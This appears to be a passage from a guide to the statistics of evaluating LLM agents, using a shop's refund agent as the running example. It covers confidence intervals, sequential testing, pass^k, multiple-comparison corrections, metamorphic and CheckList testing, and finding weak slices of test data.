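Measurement also takes a lot of computation. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities. When they sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, they needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The refund agent acts over several steps, so its tester would also have to sample, and measuring a failure probability of 0.1% for a single message takes thousands of runs. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping harmless-looking queries early to save effort.

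The forecasts never went more than a thousandfold beyond the test, and they depended on real queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries. People who want a system to fail do not keep to that distribution. A thief who finds a message that works 2% of the time can send it 100 times and, if the attempts are independent, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

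## How many runs to make and what verdict to give

The shop can check its 85% threshold with far fewer runs than it needs to measure very rare failures, but one run is not enough. Suppose the tester runs the scenario of the €80 jacket bought with a gift card once, and the agent makes the right refund. An agent with a pass rate of only 60% would also do this more often than not, so the result barely distinguishes it from an agent with a pass rate of 85%.

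### From a share of runs to an interval

With more runs, the tester can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of pass rates that fit the results. The method produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of tests. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, and Bhardwaj, in AgentAssay, both use the Wilson interval:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

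Here p̂ is the share of acceptable runs, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 46 of 50 runs are acceptable, p̂ is 0.92 and the interval is

(0.958 ± 0.084) / 1.077, or 81% to 97%.

The shop's threshold of 85% lies inside this interval, so the agent's true share could be above or below it. With 184 acceptable runs in 200, the share is still 92%, but the interval narrows to 87–95%, entirely above the threshold.

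A simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works well for large samples. But if all 50 of 50 runs are acceptable, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 50 runs can't prove that the agent is perfect. The Wilson interval for the same result is 93% to 100%. The simpler formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many results follow a bell curve. A position paper cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using the theorem for fewer than a few hundred data points.

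Both formulas assume that the runs are independent. Bhardwaj warns that some providers store responses and return the same one for identical requests. Fifty runs could then be one run copied 50 times. A provider might also update the model halfway through the test.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj turns the interval into one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the lower end of the interval is at or above the threshold, and fails if the upper end is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive. In the gift-card scenario, the verdict is therefore inconclusive after 46 acceptable runs in 50, but the agent passes after 184 in 200.

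The tester can work out in advance how many acceptable runs each verdict requires. The last column of the table gives the chance that an agent with a true pass rate of 92% earns a pass.

| Runs | Pass | Fail | Chance of a pass at 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | impossible | 13 or fewer | 0% |
| 50 | 48 or more | 37 or fewer | 23% |
| 100 | 92 or more | 78 or fewer | 59% |
| 200 | 180 or more | 160 or fewer | 88% |
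| 500 | 441 or more | 409 or fewer | over 99% |

Twenty runs are too few to pass any agent, even one that succeeds every time. The number needed depends on how far the agent's true pass rate is from the 85% threshold. An agent with a true pass rate of 86% would need about 4,900 runs to have even a 50% chance of passing. The managers might then do better to improve the agent or ask whether 85% is the right requirement.

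If a tester responds to an inconclusive result by adding runs until the agent passes, each extra look at the results gives a poor agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent at exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing a single test of 200 runs. If the tester checks after 50, 100, 150 and 200 runs and stops at the first pass, that chance roughly doubles. The tester should either fix the number of runs beforehand or use a method designed for repeated looks, such as the sequential test described below.

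### More scenarios or more runs of each

The 85% threshold applies to each scenario separately, so only runs of that scenario count towards it. The managers may also want to know the average pass rate over all the requests customers might send. Scenarios differ in difficulty, so the estimate of this average depends on which ones the tester happened to choose.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of chance. If the tester draws n scenarios at random and runs each K times, the standard error of the average is

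√[ (V_between + V_within / K) / n ].

V_between is the variance of true pass rates across scenarios. V_within is the variance of results across repeated runs of the same scenario, averaged over all scenarios. For pass-or-fail results, this is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a scenario's true pass rate. Suppose V_between is 0.04 and V_within is 0.09, which fits an average pass rate of about 85%.

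| Plan | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, one run each | 100 | 0.036 |
| 100 scenarios, five runs each | 500 | 0.024 |
| 500 scenarios, one run each | 500 | 0.016 |

Repeated runs reduce only the contribution of V_within, so with 100 scenarios the standard error cannot fall below 0.020, however many times each is run. Running 500 scenarios once each gives a more precise average than running 100 scenarios five times each. But someone has to write the 400 extra scenarios and decide their acceptable outcomes, which may cost more than the runs. A sensible compromise is to run a few dozen scenarios several times each and estimate the two variances before choosing between more scenarios and more repeats.

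If the managers care only about the 100 scenarios in the suite, V_between drops out, and five runs of each give a standard error of 0.013. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance published by NIST, calls this target benchmark accuracy, and calls performance on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Testers should therefore state in their report which of the two they are estimating.

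The guidance also recommends considering mixed models, which are regressions that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. They often give narrower intervals than simple averages but need more assumptions about the data. NIST applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, word problems about tables and logic problems. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. Scores differed less between the logic problems, but results on the same question varied more. By Miller's formula, extra runs of each question would therefore help more with the logic problems.

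### Related scenarios and paired comparisons

If the shop translates 100 scenarios into four languages, the resulting 400 tests are not independent. An agent that misreads the gift-card policy in English will probably misread it in Polish too. Miller calls each group of related tests a cluster. If the results of any two translations of a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is √(1 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6 times what the ordinary formula gives, so the 400 tests give about as much precision as 160 independent ones.

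Miller measured this effect on results from Anthropic's models. On a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one. On two reading tests with several questions about each passage, the ratios were 3.0 and 1.1. Repeated runs of a scenario also form a cluster, so a tester who treats five runs of each of 100 scenarios as 500 independent results will report a standard error of 0.016 instead of 0.024.

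Clusters make results less precise than they appear, but a tester can compare two versions of the agent more precisely by running both on the same scenarios. The tester should calculate the difference for each scenario and then average the differences. Hard scenarios lower both versions' scores, so much of their effect cancels out. Suppose each version has the variances given above, and the two versions' true pass rates have a correlation of 0.8 across scenarios. With 100 scenarios run five times each, the standard error of the difference is 0.034 if the versions get different scenarios and 0.023 if they get the same ones. With one run each, using the same scenarios helps less, because the random variation between runs doesn't cancel.

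Pairing also helps in comparing the shop's two versions, which scored 97% (new) and 96% (earlier) on the same 1,000 conversations. Suppose 27 conversations went from bad to good and 17 from good to bad. McNemar's test, which *evalci* includes, uses only these 44 changes and calculates how likely a fair coin would be to split them at least this unevenly. The probability is about 17%, so the improvement may not be real. But if all 17 losses involved gift cards and no gift-card conversation improved, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 65,000 tries.

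A test can find no significant difference between two versions even when their true success rates differ. If each version succeeds in 85 of 100 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +10 percentage points. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. He also compares a model with itself, using two independent samples, to check that the method finds no difference when there is none.

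### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make results less noisy, unless the system will also run at zero in real use, because the change can shift variance into a form the tester can't reduce.

His example is a set of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of 1, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6, totaling 1/4. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is right on every question where the probability was above one half and wrong on all the others. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

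Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at zero. For questions that a model answers with a single token, Miller suggests using the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the variance within questions without changing the model's behaviour. This doesn't work for the refund agent, because it acts over several steps.

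### Errors that more runs do not reduce

Standard errors often leave out the error from choices the tester made once and kept fixed, such as the prompt wording or the model grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Adding test items narrows the usual confidence interval without reducing the error from those fixed choices, so the interval becomes more likely to miss the true value.

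The choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score on 141 items from a safety benchmark, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. Most of the variance on a multiple-choice test with an answer key came from the questions, so spending the budget on repeating them produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following Messing's method.

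Kaplan, by contrast, found that most of the noise in his measurements came from the model under test, not the grader. He used the same grader before and after a change, so some of its bias cancelled out. Messing's analysis concerns a score that should hold for other reasonable graders too. The shop's state checks involve no grader, so they avoid this source of error.

### One success in eight, or eight in a row

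If eight customers send the same request to an agent with a 92% pass rate, the chance that all eight get an acceptable result is only 51% (0.92⁸). The chance that at least one of them does is practically 100%. Researchers call the chance of success in all k runs pass^k and the chance of at least one success pass@k. The names are easy to confuse, and pass@k is always at least as high as pass^k.

The right measure depends on who bears the consequences of the failures. A programmer who asks for eight versions of some code can test them all and keep one that works, so pass@8 is a useful figure. The refund agent acts on its first attempt, and a later success doesn't bring back money sent to the wrong account. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats success on a single run as a central measure, because users want an agent to complete a task without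 being asked again.

The measure pass^k comes from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), tau-bench judges each run with a state check. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites early tau-bench results for GPT-4o, which succeeded on 61% of single runs in the retail tasks but succeeded on all eight runs of a task only 25% of the time. If GPT-4o had the same 61% pass rate on every task, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. It must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. This calculation also assumes that runs are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that they often aren't.

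More recent models show similar gaps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra had 47%, although it ranked only fifth on single runs, with 58%. GPT-6 Astra therefore failed mostly on tasks that it seldom or never solved, and retrying those would help little. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures this consistency by dividing pass^k by the single-run rate. For GPT-6 Astra, the ratio is 0.80.

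*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage analysis. On one group of 48 tasks, with just three attempts at each, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% but all three times on only 31%.

A tester needs many runs to estimate pass^k, the chance that k runs in a row all succeed, because raising a pass rate to a high power magnifies its uncertainty. If 46 of 50 runs are acceptable, the Wilson interval for the pass rate is 81% to 97%, but the interval for eight successes in a row is 19% to 77%.

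### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

If the agent fails the first six of 200 planned runs, the tester hardly needs the rest to know that something is wrong. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a sequential test that lets the tester check the results after every run and still control the risk of error.

Suppose the gift-card scenario used to have a pass rate of 85%, and the shop wants to know whether an update has lowered it to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing such a fall. The tester keeps a score that starts at zero. Each acceptable run changes it by

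ln(0.75 / 0.85) = −0.125,

because acceptable runs are less likely at 75% than at 85%. Each unacceptable run changes it by

ln(0.25 / 0.15) = +0.511.

The test ends in favour of 85% when the score falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25, and in favour of 75% when it rises to ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89. The tester can stop early if the first 18 runs are all acceptable or the first 6 all fail. Results are usually mixed, and one failure cancels about four acceptable runs. The test takes roughly 70 runs on average if the true rate is 85% or 75%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same risks of error needs about 130.

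At a true rate of 80%, the test takes about 100 runs on average and is roughly as likely to favour 85% as 75%. A result in favour of 85% is therefore good evidence against a fall to 75%, but it doesn't show that the agent still meets the 85% threshold. A single test can take many more runs than average, so the shop should set a maximum in advance and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches it.

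### What AgentAssay's savings amount to

In a March 2026 report on AgentAssay, Bhardwaj claims much larger savings. He made 7,605 runs with five models in three scenarios, at a total cost of $227. Wald's test needed 22 runs instead of 100. He reports that the full system reduced costs by 100%, and that a method called behavioural fingerprinting detected 86% of the changes that tests of the pass rate missed. This is one author's evaluation of his own tool, and the details support weaker conclusions than his.

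Every model passed every run in the comparison of methods. A sequential test always stops at its minimum number of runs when there are no failures, so it took exactly 22 runs each time. The 78% saving is therefore a best case. In the shop's example, where the agent sometimes fails, the saving is closer to half.

The perfect pass rates also mean there was no fall in quality to detect. Fingerprinting summarises each run by features such as its length, cost and use of tools, then tests whether the averages have shifted. It may well have found real shifts, but the experiment can't show whether they mattered to users or how often the method would give a false alarm. The report gives figures for detection of 86% in a table but 79% to 80% in the text. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberately introduced faults.

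The 100% saving comes from analysing stored records of earlier runs, which requires no new runs. These records are useful for checking rules that every output must obey. But Bhardwaj points out that they can't in general show whether a new version has become worse, because no records of it exist yet. The shop can halve the runs in a comparison by reusing its records of the old agent, but it still has to run the new one.

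### Failures too rare to appear in a small test

The shop's other requirement allows fewer than 1 refund in 1,000 to go to a wrong account. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in n runs would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 runs, so the shop needs roughly 3,000 runs without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. In general, after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or about 6% for 50 runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

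If one failure occurs, the shop needs about 4,700 runs in total, and if two occur, about 6,300. It should choose the number of runs and the permitted number of failures before it starts. A test that allows no failures also often rejects good agents. An agent that sends money to a wrong account once in 2,000 runs meets the requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

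The choice of cases matters as much as their number. Running each of 15 scenarios 200 times gives 3,000 runs but little evidence about requests unlike those 15. To make a claim about all its customers, the shop needs a representative suite with as few repeats as possible.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND. The American death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If an update changes how the cars drive, the earlier miles become weaker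 evidence. This is why developers also rely on simulation and importance sampling.

### Two hundred tests at once

Suppose the shop has 200 scenarios and tests each one after every update, with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test. If an update changes nothing, about 10 scenarios will still seem worse. The chance of no false alarms is less than 1 in 20,000.

False alarms waste time and teach people to ignore real ones. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of trust in conventional software testing and cites a report from Google that flaky tests caused 3.5% of the company's automated test runs to fail.

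Holm's method, used in both AgentAssay and *evalci*, keeps the risk of even one false alarm at 5%. The tester calculates a p-value for each scenario, which is the probability of a result at least as bad if nothing has changed, and sorts the values from smallest to largest. The tester raises an alarm for the smallest if it is no more than 0.05/200, for the next if it is no more than 0.05/199, and so on, stopping at the first value that exceeds its limit. Because these limits are stricter, detecting a fall from 85% to 75% in one scenario with fixed-size tests takes up to about 320 runs instead of 130.

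A team that can investigate a few false alarms may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which instead limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Another option is to rerun the scenarios that raised alarms. A second test with fresh runs will clear about 95% of the false alarms, but a real fall now has to be detected twice. If each test misses 10% of real falls, the two together miss 19%.

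Chandrahas shows how much such a correction can matter. He compared the published scores of nine language models on a test with 14,042 questions, which makes 36 possible pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, were significant when tested individually but not after Holm's correction. Only the overall scores were public, so he couldn't use a paired comparison, which might have confirmed some of these gaps.

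When the shop requires every scenario to pass, the problem is instead that it may reject a good agent. The rule doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad one, because a single weak scenario is enough to prevent approval. But with 200 runs per scenario, an agent whose true pass rate is 92% throughout has an 88% chance of passing any one scenario and less than a 10% chance of passing all 20. With 500 runs per scenario, the chance of passing all 20 rises to about 98%, but this requires 10,000 runs in total.

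## Detecting brittle behaviour by changing what should not matter

After 500 runs of the gift-card scenario, the shop knows the agent's pass rate on one message quite precisely. But no real customer will send that exact message. One will write "voucher" instead of "gift card", another will paste in her whole order confirmation, and another will write in Polish. An agent is brittle if a change like this, which should matter little or not at all, greatly changes what it does. To find brittleness, the tester makes such changes and compares the results with and without them.

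### Metamorphic relations

Since 1998, testers have used metamorphic relations to get around the oracle problem. These relations are rules for how the output should change, if at all, when the input changes in a known way. Checking two outputs against such a rule can expose an error even if nobody knows what either output should be.

Suppose a programmer has written a sine function but has no table of correct values. She knows that sin(π − x) = sin x, so the function should return the same number for 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the two results differ by more than a rounding error, she can tell that the function is wrong without knowing that the correct value is 0.9438.

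A function can satisfy this relation and still be wrong. If the programmer squares the result by mistake, the two outputs still match. A second relation, sin(−x) = −sin x, catches the mistake, because the squared version returns the same positive number for both inputs. Testers therefore use several relations together.

To test the refund agent, the tester needs relations of no change and relations of known direction. A paraphrase of the customer's message must not change the decision. A later purchase date must not make a refund less likely, so if the agent refunds a jacket delivered 25 days ago, it should be at least as likely to refund one delivered 5 days ago. The tester can check this without knowing that the limit is 30 days. The second relation may not hold if the purchase date is so late that the jacket hasn't arrived yet, because the policy may then call for a different decision.

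Because the agent's output varies, these rules apply to probabilities. If r(x) is the probability that the agent pays the refund in situation x, then

r(paraphrase) = r(original) and r(later purchase) ≥ r(earlier purchase).

A single pair of runs that breaks one of the rules may be due to chance.

Testers can also change the training data. In *Data Diversity based Metamorphic Relation Prioritization*, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2022) do this for linear regression, using relations that involve reordering the data or rescaling the inputs. Each test can require retraining the model, so they first run the relations that change the data most. On four machine-learning programs, this found faults up to 29% faster than a random order. They also cite a study that found inconsistent behaviour in driving networks when the road scene changed. Relations for driving usually need a tolerance, because light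 rain may reasonably change the steering angle by one degree but not by twenty.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method for testing language models, called CheckList. The method draws on metamorphic testing and on earlier experiments with typos and changed names. The tester draws up a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, much like a unit test. An invariance test checks that a change to the input leaves the output the same, and a directional expectation test checks that a change to the input moves the output in the expected direction.

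They applied the method to services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the share of tests that each service failed on tweets addressed to airlines.

| Change to the tweet | Expected effect | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name with another | None | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random link or user name | None | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
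| Swap two neighbouring letters | None | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a phrase such as "You are lame." | Not more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

The researchers ignored changes of less than 0.1 in the predicted probability, so tiny shifts do not explain these figures. The services date from 2019, so the numbers have little bearing on current models, but testers can still use the method.

CheckList also helped Microsoft's team, which already tested its model carefully. In about five hours with the researchers, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those with a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had software for generating test sentences found 6.2.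 The groups had only six people each, but most of the gain seems to have come from the list rather than the software.

### Choosing a change and checking its meaning

The refund agent's tester can make at least seven kinds of change.

| What changes | Example | What should happen | How the change could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The zip broke" becomes "The zip has stopped working" | Same decision | "31 days ago" becomes "about a month ago", which loses information |
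| Format | The database returns "12 May 2026" instead of "2026-05-12" | Same decision | "05/12/2026" could also mean 5 December |
| Order | The customer describes the defect before giving the order number | Same decision | "The first item" now refers to something else |
| Irrelevant text | The customer mentions the weather | Same decision | A mention of a hospital stay may be relevant |
| Conversation length | Eight messages about delivery times come before the request | Same decision | The agent makes a promise in one of them |
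| Language | The customer writes in Polish | Same decision, with a reply in Polish | The translation turns "store credit" into "refund" |
| Tool faults | The payment tool times out | No double payment and no false confirmation | The agent may now be right to hand the case over |

Tool faults differ from the other changes because they can alter the correct decision. If the agent can't reach the payment tool, handing the case to an employee is a good outcome, and the tester would be wrong to count it as brittleness.

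For every other kind of change, someone has to check that the new version still means the same. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) defines a metamorphic relation as an implication: if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must also be related in a certain way. A pair of runs can therefore violate the implication only if the inputs are related as it requires. One of the paper's automatic misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. A model's failure to answer the altered question is not necessarily evidence of brittleness, because the question may no longer mean the same.

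A language model can write the variants, but a person who doesn't know the agent's decisions should read at least a sample. A reader who knows the decisions may find fault only with the variants the agent failed on.

### Separating brittleness from chance

Next, the tester runs the original and the variant in pairs and counts how often one run is acceptable and the other isn't. Some disagreement is normal even with identical inputs. If the agent has a pass rate of p on the original, two runs of it disagree with probability

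2p(1 − p).

At a pass rate of 90%, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If the original and a paraphrase disagree 30% of the time, chance in the original accounts for 18 points and leaves 12 to explain. With a pass rate of q on the paraphrase, the probability of disagreement is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

This equals 30% when p is 0.90 and q is 0.75. So if the scenarios are all alike, the extra 12 points of disagreement mean that the paraphrase lowered the pass rate by 15 points.

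Pass rates vary between scenarios, so the tester should measure the baseline instead of calculating it from the average pass rate. Suppose the agent always passes nine scenarios out of ten and always fails the tenth. Its average pass rate is still 90%, but two runs of the same input never disagree, so all 30 points would be due to the paraphrase. The formula gives the highest baseline possible with an average of 90%, so relying on it may understate brittleness.

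The tester runs each original twice to measure the baseline, and runs its variant once. Kaplan cites a study in which repeated runs of the same model version disagreed in 2.8% of cases in one measurement and 7.0% in another, so the baseline can be far below 18%. The comparison also needs enough pairs. With 50 pairs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between 30% and 18% is about 8 points, so chance could explain the gap. With 500 pairs of each kind, the standard error is under 3 points.

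The tester should report both pass rates and disagreement. If a paraphrase makes the agent fail ten scenarios it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the pass rate stays the same even though 20 results changed. But disagreement alone doesn't show which version the agent does worse on.

### The spread and the worst variant

A tester learns more from several variants of a scenario than from one. In an invented example, the tester runs six wordings of the same gift-card request 100 times each.

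| Wording | Acceptable runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Formal | 91 |
| Very short | 89 |
| With typos | 88 |
| Angry | 90 |
| "Voucher" instead of "gift card" | 60 |

The average over all six is 85%, which just meets the shop's threshold. But the spread, or the gap between the best and worst wording, is 31 points. The worst wording, "voucher", has a pass rate of only 60%, so customers who use it would get a wrong decision in four conversations out of ten. The team can also use this variant to see what to fix.

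The worst of several results is partly due to chance. If five wordings all have a true pass rate of 90% and the tester runs each 20 times, the lowest of the five measured pass rates will average about 82%. The tester should therefore test the worst wording again with new runs before reporting its pass rate.

Six wordings of one request also form a cluster. Kaplan tests two of a model's dispositions, using 30 questions for each disposition and six wordings of each question. Because the wordings are clustered, Kaplan counts the 180 prompts for each disposition as 30 independent items.

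### Half a million metamorphic tests

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 of them in a tool and ran about 560,000 tests on a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a text, judged sentiment, identified how two people or things are related, and decided whether one sentence follows from another. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes the tool, which is open source, so other testers can add relations.

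On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests. This figure includes ordinary variation between runs. The researchers' results allow a rough estimate of how much, because one of the 36 relations leaves the input unchanged and requires the same answer twice.

| Change to the input | Violations |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | 10% |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | 11% |
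| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Keyboard mistakes | 21% |

Capital letters and an extra sentence apparently made little or no difference, while a paraphrase added about 7 points. These differences are approximate because the mix of tasks varies between rows.

The researchers then examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be genuine errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the meaning too much or too little. Other false alarms came from the program that compared the answers. For example, it treated "son" and "successor" as different relations between Charles II and Charles I, although both are correct.

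The researchers also reran each of the 99,099 failed tests until it had ten runs. In 28% of them, the violation appeared all ten times, and in 62% it appeared at least six times. They conclude that random variation is not a major concern, which seems too optimistic because 38% of the violations appeared in half the runs or fewer. Repetition also doesn't prove that a violation is genuine. Violations due to a badly altered input recurred in all ten runs 46% of the time, compared with 21% for genuine ones, because a question that no longer makes sense will cause problems every time.

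Metamorphic tests also miss many errors. Checked against answer keys, the models got about 37% of the original inputs wrong. In nearly three quarters of those cases the relation still held, usually because the model was wrong in the same way both times. Similarly, an agent that refunds every gift-card purchase to a bank account, whatever the wording, passes every paraphrase test. In about 11% of all tests, the original answer was correct but the relation was violated, so an answer key for the originals would not have exposed the problem. The refund agent's tester therefore needs both metamorphic tests and tests with answer keys.

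### Recent agents

The three models in that experiment are now old, and none of them was using tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from the spring of 2026. The agents worked on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web and working with files. The researchers ran every task five times unchanged, and then made three kinds of change:

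- GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce.
- Software changed the format of data and tools, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" or from "reservation_id" to "reservationId".
- Software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls.

Format changes and faults had little effect on most models, but the effect of paraphrases varied widely between models. Most of the leading models coped well with them on the airline tasks, but several did markedly worse on GAIA. The researchers suggest that airline tasks allow only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, whereas on the open web it can lead an agent into an entirely different search. If this explanation is right, the refund agent has an advantage, because it also has only a few tools.

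The result for faults is weaker than it looks because few faults reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%, so the agent encounters a fault in only about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls would encounter a fault in about 19% of runs, and even if it failed all of those runs, it would keep about 81% of its original success rate. Scores near 100% therefore show that agents usually coped with these faults, but they don't show that agents can cope with a tool that fails often.

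Most of the faults were also obvious. Nine in ten were timeouts, error messages, rate limits or lost connections, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty data. None were outdated records or payments that went through despite an error message, either of which could cost the shop much more.

The paraphrases are also a weakness because the researchers describe filtering out formatting errors and very short texts, but don't report having people check that the meaning stayed the same. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A variant mentions France and Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. Other variants may have made tasks harder.

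The study measures robustness by dividing the success rate after the change by the original success rate, with a maximum of 1. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 80 out of 100 in the original wording and tasks 21 to 100 after a paraphrase. Its robustness score is 1, even though the result changed on 40 tasks. A tester who wants to find brittle scenarios should therefore compare results task by task.

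### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring

Many studies report that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this effect comes from how answers are scored. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions.

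One of the models was Gemma-2, a small model from Google, and one of the benchmarks was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A common scoring method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemma-2 wrote its own answers and a model graded them, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable.

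The oracle must accept every correct answer in any form, but it doesn't have to be a model grader. For mathematics problems, the researchers used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and the results were about as stable as with the grader. The refund agent's state check accepts any correct payment because it ignores the wording of the reply.

Better scoring removes most of the variation in the average, but the template still affects whether some individual answers are right. People judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 73% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, that figure was only 52%.

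Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but their results support this better for averages than for single questions. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the average hardly moved, yet 14% of the 50 questions had mixed results across templates. Gains on some questions must have offset losses on others. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the differences, although small rounding effects could explain a few.

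The shop controls the wording of the agent's instructions, so it can test several versions, choose one and keep it fixed. But it cannot control how customers word their messages, and a stable average does not help a customer whose message is among the mixed results.

### Finding weak slices

The tester can only change what she thinks to change. Slice discovery instead searches existing results for groups of cases where the agent does badly. A slice is a subset of cases that share a feature, such as messages in Polish.

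The simplest method is to record the features of every run, calculate the pass rate for each feature and each pair of features, and look at the lowest rates. Software can also help find slices that nobody has named. It converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar lists, then groups similar messages and picks out the groups with many failures. A person reads those messages and describes what they have in common.

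Suppose the agent fails 100 of 2,000 runs, or 5%. In one group of 60 messages, it fails 24, or 40%, and the tester notices that these customers are writing about something another person ordered. Some of the hundreds of groups searched will have high failure rates by chance, so the tester writes 50 new messages of this kind. About 20 failures would confirm that the weakness is real, while two or three would mean that the high rate in the first group was probably due to chance.

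Kaplan took the same precaution. In a preliminary run, he measured seven dimensions of a model's behaviour before and after further training. Two dimensions changed, although the overall score did not. Because he had picked those two after seeing the results, he wrote new questions for them and reported only the results from those questions.

A slice of the test data can be too broad to reveal a weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues found that on film reviews containing a negation, two research models did well: BERT judged 91.5% correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. But on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. Presumably, most negations in the reviews were easier, or other words indicated the right answer.

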